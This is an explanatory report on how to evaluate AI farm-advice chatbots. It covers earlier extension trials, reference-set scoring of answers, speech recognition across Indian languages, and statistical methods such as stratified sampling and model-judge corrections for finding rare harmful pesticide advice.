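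Feder, Murgai and Quizon (2004) tested the effects of farmer field schools in *Sending Farmers Back to School*, with data on the same Indonesian households from 1991 and 1999. They used a version of difference-in-differences, which compares the change among participants with the change among other farmers. Suppose participants' yields rise from 5.0 to 5.4 tonnes per hectare while other farmers' rise from 4.5 to 4.9. Participants end half a tonne ahead, but both groups gained 0.4 tonnes, so the estimated effect of the school is zero. They found no significant effect on yields or pesticide use, either for graduates or for their neighbours. A companion paper, *The Acquisition and Diffusion of Knowledge*, found that graduates had learned a modest amount and that the knowledge had not spread detectably to others in the village.

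The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the schools. This mattered in Kenya, where the poorer areas caught up. Indonesia went through a severe economic crisis between the two surveys. If it hit the villages with schools harder, it could have hidden a real benefit.

Waddington and colleagues (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes*, a systematic review that pooled evaluations from many countries. On average, participants' yields rose by about 13% and their profits by about 19%, and they used less pesticide. Neighbours who did not attend gained little. The favourable results came mainly from small projects measured within a couple of years, and most of the studies had weak comparison groups. The few evaluations of national programmes over longer periods did not find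 similar gains.

The Indonesian result and the pooled average may both be right, because a pilot often has the best trainers and the keenest farmers. Software will not get worse the way teaching does when a programme hires thousands of trainers in a hurry, but the users of an AI service do change as it grows. Later users may speak languages the system handles badly, or may have signed up only because an agent had a registration target. A good result from a pilot with a few hundred volunteers is therefore weak evidence about a service with a million users, even if the model is identical.

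Most neighbours of contact farmers and field school graduates learned little from them, and the lead farmers who use Farmer.Chat in Kenya have much the same role. A deployer should therefore ask some of a lead farmer's neighbours what they heard before counting them among the people it reaches. The advice that does spread from farm to farm tends to be simple. In Gautam's data, basic messages such as when to plant spread through friends and family with little help from agents, while advice on fertiliser and plant protection did not. If the same holds for AI advice, the name of a wrong pesticide will probably spread further than a careful explanation of when to spray.

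### Trials of advice by phone

Randomised trials deal with selection bias by using a lottery to choose which farmers get the advice, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start. Cole and Fernando ran a two-year trial of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2021. Cotton farmers could call a voice service, record a question and later hear an agronomist's answer. The service also sent them recorded advice. AI phone lines now offer a similar service without the human expert.

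Farmers who received the service relied more on it for information and less on other sources, and took up the inputs it recommended for cotton. Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*, describe the gain more narrowly, as an increase in the reported use of recommended seeds. Earlier drafts by Cole and Fernando reported higher yields, but their published article found no systematic evidence of gains in yields or profits. Farmers evidently trusted the service and acted on its advice, but it is still uncertain whether they ended up better off.

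Fabregas and colleagues ran much larger tests themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, three organisations sent text messages to maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda, in six experiments with a total of 128,000 farmers. The texts recommended agricultural lime, which makes soil less acid. In four experiments, the texts also recommended types of fertiliser that few local farmers used. Some farmers bought their inputs from One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that was also sending the texts, so the researchers could use its sales records. They gave the other farmers, including those in the control group, discount coupons and counted how many each group redeemed in local shops.

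Across the six experiments combined, the texts raised the odds of following a recommendation by a factor of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.29). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so this does not mean that 22% more farmers followed the advice. If 10% of farmers would have bought lime anyway, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.22 gives 0.136, which converts back to a probability of 0.136/1.136, or 11.9%. The texts therefore add about 2 percentage points, and the researchers found the same when they measured the effect directly. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to gains of 1.4 and 2.5 points.

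The change in use that an odds ratio represents depends on how many farmers already use the product. An odds ratio of 1.22 corresponds to an increase from 2% of farmers to 2.4%, or from 50% to 55%. If a deployer reports only the ratio, readers can't tell how much use of the product changed.

Two extra buyers per hundred farmers can be worthwhile because texts are so cheap. Some Kenyan services charged less than $0.003 per text. Sending ten texts to each of 1,000 farmers would cost about $30 and produce about 19 extra buyers, or roughly $1.60 per buyer before fixed costs. Fabregas and colleagues estimate benefits of 46 times the cost for a programme large enough to make the fixed costs negligible. They did not measure yields, so this figure depends on agronomists' estimates of how lime and fertiliser affect maize.

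Small effects also explain why earlier trials of phone advice seemed to contradict one another. In Kenya, texts from an agribusiness to sugar cane growers raised yields in one trial and had no significant effect in another, and a text service in India had no detectable effect. Suppose that advice raises adoption from 10% to 12%, and that six teams each test it on 4,000 farmers, half of them in a control group. On average, three teams would find a significant effect and three would not, although the advice worked equally well everywhere. A team would need about 3,800 farmers in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the effect. The six actual experiments also had a mix of significant and non-significant results, and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the relative effect was the same in all of them.

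They also compared farmers' survey answers with purchase records. For lime, the surveys showed a larger effect than the records did. Some farmers who reported buying lime may have bought it elsewhere. But in one project, farmers whose answers did not match the records were less able to name the shop they had used, and more likely to name one that had no lime in stock then. There was no such gap for fertiliser, so a deployer cannot correct farmers' reports by subtracting a fixed percentage. If answers about a recent purchase are this unreliable, the Kenyan adoption dates that farmers recalled from a decade earlier deserve little confidence.

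Adding detail about local soils, using wording based on behavioural research, and following up with a phone call from a field officer made no detectable difference to the texts' effect. Repeating the message helped a little. The effect on purchases faded after one season unless the texts continued, and it was no smaller among farmers who already knew about the products. The messages probably worked partly as reminders that arrived when farmers were deciding what to buy. A chatbot that only answers questions does not remind anyone, so an AI service may have to send unprompted messages to get the same benefit.

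The design of these trials does not transfer directly to a chatbot. Farmers who got the texts in a given area all received roughly the same recommendation, so the researchers could count purchases of a few products. An AI service may tell one farmer to buy lime, another to wait for rain and a third to stop spraying, and there is no record of what it would have told farmers in the control group. Researchers could pick a few recommendations that the system should give to nearly everyone in an area, such as lime on very acid soils, and count purchases of those products in both groups. This would measure only part of the advice and would miss any harm done by unusual answers.

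## Testing answers against expert knowledge

A randomised trial takes at least a season and thousands of farmers, but a deployer can check a system's answers within days by asking it farmers' questions and comparing its replies with what agronomists would have said. This check doesn't show whether farmers follow the advice or whether it improves their harvests, but it can expose a bad model before any farmer uses it.

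### Building a reference set

A reference set pairs questions with reference answers, which are answers that agronomists have written or corrected. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, a March 2026 study by Digital Green, explains how the organization built one.

The team took real questions from Farmer.Chat and used software to group similar ones. About 20% of the question types made up 70% of the traffic, so reviewers started with those, along with neglected topics and questions that the model had answered with low confidence. A model drafted each answer, and the four reviewers marked errors and gaps and rewrote the draft with local details such as approved pesticides and planting dates. The reviewers had five to ten years of experience as extension officers, agronomists or farmer trainers. They excluded drafts that recommended banned pesticides or left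 out required safety instructions. Digital Green has reviewed more than 25,000 question-answer pairs from four countries this way, and the study used 11,966 of them from Bihar.

Correcting model drafts is faster than writing answers, but it probably pulls the reference answers towards what models already tend to write. Starting with common questions also leaves gaps. For example, it would probably miss a request to clear weeds and pests from sesame in one go by drone.

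The AIEP agronomists in Kenya and India wrote their reference answers themselves, according to Collis and colleagues. They chose some of the questions and drew others from 28,896 that farmers had asked in the pilots. The resulting set is more independent of the models but has only 114 questions.

Reza and colleagues copied the answers for KrishokChat, their Bengali test, word for word from 284 government publications, so that anyone can trace an answer to its page. They also collected 1,000 real questions, 300 of them from interviews with farmers. Finding the right passage for these questions was slow, because the same symptom can fit many crops. For a typical question, they narrowed 2,946 passages to between 5 and 15 candidates, and one researcher then chose among these.

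### Scoring an answer fact by fact

Digital Green's method, DG-Eval, checks answers fact by fact, because one mark for a whole answer doesn't show what was wrong with it. A language model splits both the reference answer and the system's answer into individual facts, then looks for facts in the two answers that mean the same thing.

One of the study's reference answers tells a rice farmer to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, and to make sure the soil is moist first. That makes five facts. Suppose that the system instead tells the farmer to apply 120 kg per acre, with some further advice:

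| Reference answer | System's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg of urea per hectare | 120 kg of urea per acre | Contradiction |
| Two doses | Two doses | Match |
| First dose at 21 days | First dose after three weeks | Match |
| Second dose at 45 days | Second dose at 45 days | Match |
| Moist soil before application | – | Missing |
| – | Spread it in the evening | Extra |
| – | Add 25 kg of zinc sulphate per hectare | Extra |

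Recall is the share of the reference facts that the system's answer contains, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Precision is the share of the system's facts that appear in the reference, here 3 of 6, or 50%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 55%. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two, so a system cannot score well by stating very few facts or by listing as many as possible.

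A contradiction is a fact in the system's answer that conflicts with the reference, such as a different dose, a different date, or "do" in place of "do not". If an answer gives a per-hectare urea dose as a per-acre dose, the farmer would apply roughly two and a half times too much, because an acre is about 0.4 hectares. Yet recall counts this mistake as only one missed fact, the same as leaving out the mention of moist soil, so DG-Eval has to count contradictions separately.

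Precision falls when an answer includes sound advice that the reference omits. The advice on zinc is sound on many zinc-poor soils, but it lowers precision as much as a made-up pesticide would.

DG-Eval also grades whether an answer is specific, meaning that it includes details like the crop, the quantity and the time. This helps identify vague advice, but it doesn't measure correctness. In one of the study's examples, an answer recommends the insecticide imidacloprid at 5 millilitres per litre of water, when the reference gives 0.5. The answer would still count as specific because it includes a product, a quantity and an action to take.

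### What Digital Green found

The researchers gave GPT-4o Mini extra training, called fine-tuning, on facts from the reviewed answers, then tested it on 1,197 questions not used in that training. The table shows a few of the 15 configurations they compared.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on reviewed answers | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
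| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on a larger, partly synthetic set | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled GPT-4o Mini's recall but lowered its precision by 11 points. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had by far the highest precision because it stated very few facts. Low recall is not always a fault, since the average reference answer contains about nine facts, more than a farmer could easily remember from a phone call.

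Four agronomists also compared the answers of the two GPT-4o Mini versions blind, and preferred the fine-tuned version's answer on 203 of 308 questions. Each question had only one judge, who could not declare a tie, so the true margin may be smaller.

General-purpose methods gave the opposite result. FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, fell from 0.72 to 0.68 after fine-tuning, and RAGAS, which checks them against retrieved documents, fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Wikipedia has little about rice growing in Bihar, so the fall may not reflect a change in accuracy. The fine-tuned model may also be making more claims that are hard to verify.

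These figures do not describe what farmers hear from Farmer.Chat, because the live service retrieves documents and the study tested models without retrieval.

### Is a missing fact worse than a wrong one?

Digital Green's researchers accept the loss of precision because, they argue, leaving out a safety precaution or a dose is riskier than including a slightly imprecise recommendation. They advise others to favour recall where safety matters.

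Based on the average scores, for a question with nine reference facts, GPT-4o Mini would produce about four facts before fine-tuning, one or two of them with no match in the reference. After fine-tuning, it would produce nearly nine, four of them unmatched. The study reports elsewhere that fine-tuned models produce only about 40% more facts, in which case the number of unmatched facts would not quite double. The published scores don't show how many of the unmatched facts are harmless additions like the zinc.

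The researchers also compare an omission with a *slightly* imprecise recommendation, but a wrong recommendation can be much worse. If the app in Chuzhou had left out fomesafen, its advice would have been less complete and Wu would have had more weeds, but the crop would have lived. However, an answer that names the right pesticide but omits the dilution or the waiting time before harvest is dangerous. The researchers' claim therefore seems right about the details that go with a product and wrong about the choice of product.

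Missing precautions are also easier to repair than a wrong choice of chemical, which added safety advice cannot correct. In Digital Green's design, a second model turns the facts into a conversational reply and adds safety advice automatically. The best of three models tried for this step raised the average safety score from 3.44 to 4.10 out of 5.

KrishokChat offers some further evidence, because Reza and colleagues counted correct treatments and unsupported chemicals separately. Without any documents, the best model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5, gave the correct treatment on 43.64% of questions, but 15.90% of its answers contained chemical advice that the official source did not support. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct treatment on only 12.43% of questions, with unsupported chemical advice in 1.73% of its answers. When the researchers supplied the correct passage, Llama's rate of correct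 treatments rose to 30.64% and its rate of unsupported chemical advice rose to 5.49%, while Gemini's rate of unsupported chemical advice fell to 4.91%. Good documents can evidently increase correct answers and reduce unsupported chemical advice for a model that already answers freely, but they may make a cautious model more dangerous as well as more helpful.

Contradictions are the most direct evidence on safety, but Digital Green's test found too few to show which system was safer. On 200 pesticide questions, the contradiction rate was 1.4% for the fine-tuned model with the second step and 3.2% for the baseline, or about 3 cases against 6. If the two systems were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about half the time. Telling such rates apart reliably would take roughly 1,100 pesticide questions per system. Even a clear difference would not show whether the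 fine-tuning or the second step caused it, since the comparison changed both. The researchers call the result preliminary.

For pesticide advice, an all-or-nothing score is probably more useful than recall or precision. *Pezego-HITL*, the Ghanaian design, uses a score called the Policy Alignment Rate, which passes an answer only if it satisfies every rule on a list, for example that the product is registered and that the advice respects the interval before harvest. If there were five rules and a system kept each one 95% of the time, independently, only 77% of its answers would pass (0.95 to the power of 5). On 1,240 simulated pest cases the full system reached 94%, so about 74 drafts broke at least one rule before an extension officer saw them. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers, did the scoring. Its agreement with human experts was 0.77 on the kappa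 statistic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How newer models score

The newest models in Digital Green's comparison date from 2025, and several are older. Models from late 2025 scored much higher on the first test from AI AgriBench, a consortium of universities, companies and nonprofits. The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026) announced the test in January. The test has 416 questions and answers drawn from the publications of American agricultural universities, and three model judges mark each answer from 0 to 100. AI AgriBench's technical description, *AI-AgriBench*, lists GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models and reports that several systems scored above 95 for accuracy and more than half scored above 90. Adding retrieval to a leading model made no significant difference. The models did about as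 well on 146 questions from documents published after September 2024, which most of the models could not have seen in training.

These results are strong evidence that lack of general agronomic knowledge is no longer the main problem, at least for the best models in English. They do not show that 95% of answers are safe to follow. The accuracy score is an average over whole answers, and the developers acknowledge that it can miss a wrong fact in a long answer. GPT-4o Mini wrote the questions from passages and was told to avoid references to particular regions, so the questions are neatly phrased and omit local conditions. The test also leaves out the choice of seed varieties and products, which is what a farmer in a shop most needs help with.

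KrishokChat requires the exact chemical, dose and unit from a Bangladeshi publication, in Bengali, which explains much of the gap between 44% and 95%. Model quality explains some of the rest, since Reza and colleagues tested mostly small or inexpensive models. However, low-cost services are likely to use models of this kind.

Photographs and open-ended diagnosis remain harder for models than text. Ranario and Earles (2025) tested models on 248,000 images from 27 collections of crop diseases, pests and weeds. The best general model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the right label from a multiple-choice list about 62% of the time, well behind a small program trained for the task. *AgriGym* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let models gather evidence before advising, for instance by enlarging part of a photo or searching for similar cases. A judge then marked the advice out of 4 and the investigation out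 of 6. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, got 2.63 and 4.41, while GPT-4o got 1.70 and 3.48. Marking the investigation separately helps because a model can guess the right disease without looking for evidence, and may guess wrong next time.

The source of the questions matters as much as the scoring. *AgriEval*, a Chinese test, uses university examinations and assignments. *AgMMU* (Gauba, Pi and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from 116,231 conversations between American growers and extension experts. Growers' questions, unlike exam questions, often leave out information needed to answer them. Chatbots can also struggle with specialised crops. Vegetable Growers News (2026), a trade magazine, reported a test on greenhouse cucumbers in which accuracy varied widely and even the best chatbots had "significant limitations".

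Model judges make this testing affordable, but they are better at spotting a poor system than at ranking good ones. When Collis and colleagues had agronomists rate several models' answers to the AIEP questions, the ratings were very high and did not differ significantly between models. A model judge gave similar marks on average, but its marks correlated only weakly to moderately with the agronomists'. This is partly to be expected, since marks vary little when nearly every answer gets a high one. Scoring answers by counting shared words worked worse.

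### Language, region and the farmer's sex

Digital Green tested questions in English, although farmers in Bihar mostly speak to the service in other languages. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) used GPT-4o to compare automatic transcripts of farmers' questions with correct ones and rate how useful each would be for answering the farmer. With the best speech system for each language, 18.4% of Hindi transcripts, 11.9% of Telugu transcripts and 21.9% of Odia transcripts were rated unusable. A model that answered 95% of correctly transcribed questions well would therefore answer at most about 78% of such Hindi recordings well.

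Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, would have ranked the languages differently. It is the number of wrong, missing or added words relative to the length of the correct transcript, and it was 16.2% for Hindi and 33.2% for Telugu. The rankings may differ because Telugu farmers ask shorter questions, because the errors fall on less important words, or because GPT-4o judged the two languages by different standards. Word error rate also counts a missed crop name the same as a missed "the". *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) points to a Hindi comparison in which the system with the lowest word error rate ranked fifth on a measure weighted towards farming words. A deployer should score farming words separately.

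A speech recogniser and a translator that each work well can perform badly when combined. For Gikuyu, spoken in Kenya, the AIEP partners recorded more than 500 farmers and trained the best speech recogniser then available, but the combination of recogniser and translator did much worse. Gikuyu puts accent marks on some vowels, different models write the marks differently, and the translator gave substantially different results depending on which marks it received. A deployer therefore has to test the whole chain in each language, starting from recordings.

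There is less evidence on how the quality of advice varies by region. Digital Green's reviewers found that nutrient ratios apply across countries but advice on rice pests does not. The study's scores come only from Bihar, where F1 was 61.1% for irrigation, 44.6% for harvest timing overall, and 22.7% for the harvest timing of vegetables. The 211 questions cover 19 combinations of crop and topic, or about 11 each, so a single low score may be due to chance. A deployer could learn more about regional differences by asking the same question for several districts and having local agronomists grade the answers.

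*How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, by Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions about women farmers. All five agreed that women can farm as well as men. But when asked about technology to reduce women's workload in India, three of the models mainly suggested hand weeders and simple seed planters instead of power weeders and motorised sprayers. Some answers also told women that they "can" get land or inputs without mentioning how hard this is in India, where women own about 11% of farmland. An agronomist might find no factual errors in these answers.

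The models are old, and the test recorded only their first replies. All its questions were about women, so it can't show whether a man would have got better advice. Sending the same question twice, with only the farmer's sex changed, would settle that with little extra work.

### What a reference set cannot see

*Beyond the model*, an International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) publication by Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues, divides evaluation into three levels. The model level covers the language model's knowledge and reasoning. The system level covers whether the whole service is relevant and usable for the farmer. The process level covers governance, risk management and the role of human experts. Reference sets belong to the first level, and they cover even that incompletely.

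Experts can legitimately disagree about the right answer. Digital Green's reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less on timing or on organic against chemical methods. If the reference answer recommends a chemical spray and the system recommends neem oil, the system gets no credit, although both may work. Digital Green records both options when its reviewers know of a real alternative. AI AgriBench kept only questions that every reviewer rated good. Of the 663 questions that had more than one reviewer, at least 85, or about one in eight, were rated good by one expert and not good by another. Dropping them makes the scores more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than advising real farmers. The right answer also often depends on the farm. Collis and colleagues found that it could depend on the previous crop, the fertiliser already applied, and what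 the farmer could afford or get through a subsidy.

Vague questions are also hard to score by recall. If the system rightly asks which crop the farmer means, its reply contains no facts, so its recall is zero. MIRAGE, a test built from real consultations, scores whether a system chooses to ask or to answer, according to the University of Illinois' *Benchmarking Research and AI AgriBench*. Whether a system should decline to answer depends on its confidence, which needs separate tests.

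Gains on tidy questions can also disappear when farmers ask in their own words. When no model had documents to consult, KrishokChat's fine-tuned model beat every untuned model on general questions, with a word-overlap F1 of 0.314. On real farmers' questions, its F1 fell to 0.117, and the share of its answers with unsupported content rose from about 20% to 41%. Three other models also scored lower on the real questions, but two scored higher. Word overlap is a crude measure here because a short, correct answer shares few words with a page from a manual.

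Reference answers also go out of date. Digital Green's researchers estimate that pesticide approvals and pest resistance change within one to three years. After a regulator withdraws a product, a system scored against an old reference set will lose marks for omitting the product and gain marks for recommending it. This is a process fault, since somebody has to own the set and revise it. Storing a date and a source with every fact would let staff find all the answers that name a withdrawn product. Publishing a reference set also makes scores less reliable, because later models may be trained on it and score well from memory. Digital Green has released its set, while the AIEP partners and AI AgriBench keep their answers private.

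Testing answers against a reference set also misses problems farmers have using an app. Precision Development, a nonprofit that runs advisory services, watched farmers use one of its apps and found that many had trouble with the buttons for temperature, prices and language because they tapped the written labels when only the icons worked. A farmer who cannot find the language button may get a correct answer in a language she cannot read.

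## Checking live conversations for rare harmful answers

A reference set contains only questions that somebody thought to include. Live conversations also contain unexpected requests, such as Wu's for one spray against both weeds and insects, but there may be only one harmful answer among a thousand sound ones. A deployer usually has only a few agronomists to look for it, so it matters a lot which answers they read.

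### How many answers to read

Suppose a service gives 1.5 million answers a year and one in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 1,500 harmful answers a year, or about four a day. An agronomist who reads 100 answers picked at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

If a fraction *p* of answers is harmful, the chance that *n* random answers include at least one harmful one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001, this chance reaches 95% at about 3,000 answers. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one agronomist six weeks of full-time work. The agronomist would find about three of the 1,500 harmful answers expected in every 1.5 million.

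A deployer that reads 300 random answers and finds no harm can say only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below about 1%, because a 1% rate would still produce a clean sample about 5% of the time. That could still mean 15,000 harmful answers a year. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after *n* clean reviews is 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same limit in safety tests of language models, where 2,000 runs typically produce no failure. The rule of thumb then gives an upper limit of 0.15%, but the true rate could be a hundred times lower.

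Measuring the rate of harmful answers takes far more reviews than finding one case. An agronomist who finds three harmful answers in 3,000 can place the true rate only between about 0.2 and 2.9 per 1,000. If the true rate is 1 per 1,000, the deployer would need about 43,000 reviews to estimate it to within 30%. If the rate falls to a tenth of that, the deployer would need ten times as many reviews for the same relative precision.

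These sums concern different farmers asking different questions, but a language model can also answer the same question soundly 500 times and wrongly once. *ALE* and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) offer ways to estimate how often this happens without generating huge numbers of replies. *ALE* artificially makes the failure more common, measures its rate, and uses that to calculate the original rate. Weighted ensemble sampling tracks replies as the model writes them and puts more computation into the most informative partial replies. Both methods start from a given question and a specified failure, so a deployer could use them on a few dangerous questions, such as the dose of a common insecticide. They would not have identified Wu's question in advance. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that failures nobody saw in development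 are likely to become prominent in use because of the volume of replies.

### Reading where the harm is

Harmful answers probably cluster in a few subjects, and a deployer can use this to save a great deal of reading. Suppose that questions about pesticide doses make up 5% of traffic but 80% of the harm:

| Group | Answers a year | Harmful answers | Rate | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one |
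|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide doses | 75,000 | 1,200 | 1.6% | About 190 |
| Everything else | 1,425,000 | 300 | 0.02% | About 14,200 |

An agronomist can read 190 answers in two days. The 1.6% is an assumption, but it is close to the 1.4% contradiction rate that Digital Green found for its better system on 200 pesticide questions. Doses more than twice the recommended amount were rarer in that test, with at most two cases for any system.

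Statisticians call this method stratified sampling. To get the overall rate, the deployer multiplies each group's rate by its share of traffic and adds the results: 0.05 × 1.6% + 0.95 × 0.021% = 0.1%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be far too high, because reviewers deliberately read a larger share of the high-risk group.

How to divide the reviews depends on their purpose. To find as many harmful answers as possible, reviewers should read almost nothing but pesticide answers. To estimate the overall rate, they also need to read the other answers, which are rarely harmful but numerous enough to affect the total. The usual rule, Neyman allocation, assigns reviews in proportion to each group's share of traffic multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's rate of harmful answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) cites recent work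 that adapts the rule to language models. In this example, Neyman allocation assigns about 940 of 3,000 reviews to pesticide doses and 2,060 to everything else. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 7,400 random reviews, and the agronomists find about 15 harmful answers instead of the three expected from 3,000 random reviews.

Sorting by the farmer's question can put an answer in the wrong group. Wu asked how to get rid of weeds and pests, but the reply introduced four chemicals and a plan for spraying them. A deployer should therefore sort by the answer, such as by searching every reply for the names of active ingredients and brands. The search would still miss misspelled names, which is another reason to keep reading some of the remaining answers.

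### Model judges and false alarms

*Generative AI for Farming* (Loukides, 2024) reports that Digital Green reviewed 15% of Farmer.Chat's logs by hand in 2024. With about 300,000 questions at the time, that would be 45,000 reviews. Reviewing the same share of the 8 million answers the service had given by June 2026 would take one person about 50 years. Digital Green's *Expert Support case study* (2024) explains that the organisation was already adding an AI model to judge answers by October 2024.

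A model judge can check every conversation, but it misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it doesn't flag. Suppose 1,500 of 1.5 million answers are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. It would flag 1,200 of the harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones, or about 30,000, so only about 4% of the flagged answers would be harmful.

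This happens because harmful answers are rare, and any test for a rare condition has the same problem. If the deployer runs the same judge only on answers about pesticide doses, 960 of its roughly 2,440 flags are correct, or 39%.

Even if only 4% of flagged answers are harmful, the flags are useful for deciding which answers people should read. An agronomist would find one harmful answer in every 26 flagged ones, compared with one in every 1,000 picked at random. But automatically blocking every flagged answer would be a bad idea, because about 30,000 farmers a year would lose a sound answer.

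The agronomists also have to read some answers that the judge passed, to learn what it misses. Neyman allocation can set this split too, assigning about 220 of the pesticide group's 1,000 reviews to flagged answers and 780 to unflagged ones. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 3,100 random pesticide reviews, and the agronomists find about 90 harmful answers instead of the 16 they would find in 1,000 random reviews.

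*Pezego-HITL*, the Ghanaian design, shows that these assumed error rates are realistic. Extension officers at training workshops reviewed 135 AI-drafted pest reports, accepted 116 and made substantive changes to 19. The judge, GPT-5.5-pro, flagged 16 of those 19 and 2 of the 116, for a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 98%. (The paper's stated accuracy of 91.9% and kappa of 0.77 do not fit these counts, which give 96.3% and about 0.84.)

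In that sample, 16 of the judge's 18 flags were right. That share was high because one draft in seven needed changes. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, only about 5% of the same judge's flags would be right. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because the sample is small. Two false alarms in 116 are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 6%, or between 3,000 and 90,000 false alarms over 1.5 million answers.

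The officers' changes are only a rough guide to harm. In 16 of the 19 drafts they changed, they edited the advice on pesticide choice or dose, but some of these edits only added a local brand name or the amount per backpack sprayer. The officers may also have accepted faults that the judge accepted, because they started from the AI's draft and people tend to approve what is already in front of them.

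The judge then marked 1,240 simulated pest reports, producing the system's 94% pass rate. These reports probably contain fewer vague or garbled questions than farmers' real messages. The system answered 739 of them by reusing an approved answer for the same crop, pest and growth stage. Reusing answers this way would make a live service easier to check, since one review of a stored answer covers every farmer who receives it, but an officer's mistaken approval would also affect all of those farmers.

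Judges may do worse in other languages or on local rules. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Question Answering with Multilingual LLMs* (2025), a study of farm questions in English, Hindi and Punjabi, used human graders throughout because the researchers considered automated grading inadequate for country-specific answers. Judges have improved since then, but a deployer should still measure their sensitivity and specificity in each language.

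### Correcting the judge's count

The judge in the main example flags 2.08% of all answers, about 20 times the true rate of harm. A deployer that knows the judge's error rates can correct the figure with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0208 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0008 / 0.78, or about 0.1%.

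The raw count can also be too low. In the Ghanaian simulation, the judge marked as faulty 38% of the answers from a language model with no documents or checks, and 6% of those from the full system. Correcting for the error rates from the workshop changes these to about 44% and 5%. The first figure rises because the judge misses many faults when faults are common, and the second falls because most of its alarms are false when faults are rare.

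The correction is unreliable when harmful answers are very rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the deployer believes the judge's specificity is 98%, the formula gives 0.23% when the specificity is really 97.9%, and a negative rate when it is really 98.1%. To measure specificity with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, agronomists would have to grade nearly 20,000 harmless answers.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for when a corrected judge estimates the error rate more precisely than experts who grade the same number of random answers. By that formula, a judge that is right 98% of the time on both good and bad answers helps only when the error rate is above about 2%. To help when the error rate is one in 1,000, it would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where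 people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough, although a judge passed on an easier test.

Prediction-powered inference works the other way round. It starts from the experts' own sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a refined version:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate on all answers − judge's flag rate in the sample)

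Suppose agronomists read 1,000 random pesticide answers and find 14 harmful, or 1.4%. The judge flagged 2.8% of those 1,000 but 3.25% of all pesticide answers, so the sample happens to contain too few suspicious answers and probably too few harmful ones. To correct for this, the 0.45-point gap is multiplied by λ, which depends on how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the experts' and would be about 0.39 for this judge. The estimate rises to 1.4% + 0.39 × 0.45%, or about 1.6%. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay at about 1.4%.

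For pesticide answers, the adjustment makes 1,000 expert reviews as precise as about 1,440 would be without it. Across all traffic, where the judge's flags are nearly all false, the gain is only about 3%. Using the judge to choose what the experts read therefore helps much more in this example than using it to adjust their results, though the adjustment takes little extra work once the judge has run. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found the adjustment more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

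Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the experts' sample comes from a period with a different error rate, so the deployer has to keep drawing new samples. The Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid when the error rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Fiedler found that a judge's error rates may change with the model being judged. He scored judges by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading answers from one model and 0.09 when grading another's. Using a single correction for both models made the better one look worse, with apparent confidence. A deployer that switches to a new language model therefore needs experts to grade a sample of its answers before relying on any corrected figure. *Robust LLM Evaluation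 with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends the idea to groups of questions, with separate judge error rates for each.

### Checking the reviewers

All of this assumes that the agronomists make no mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless answer in 500 as harmful, 3,000 reviews will produce about six false alarms along with the three real cases. A second person therefore needs to read every answer marked as harmful.

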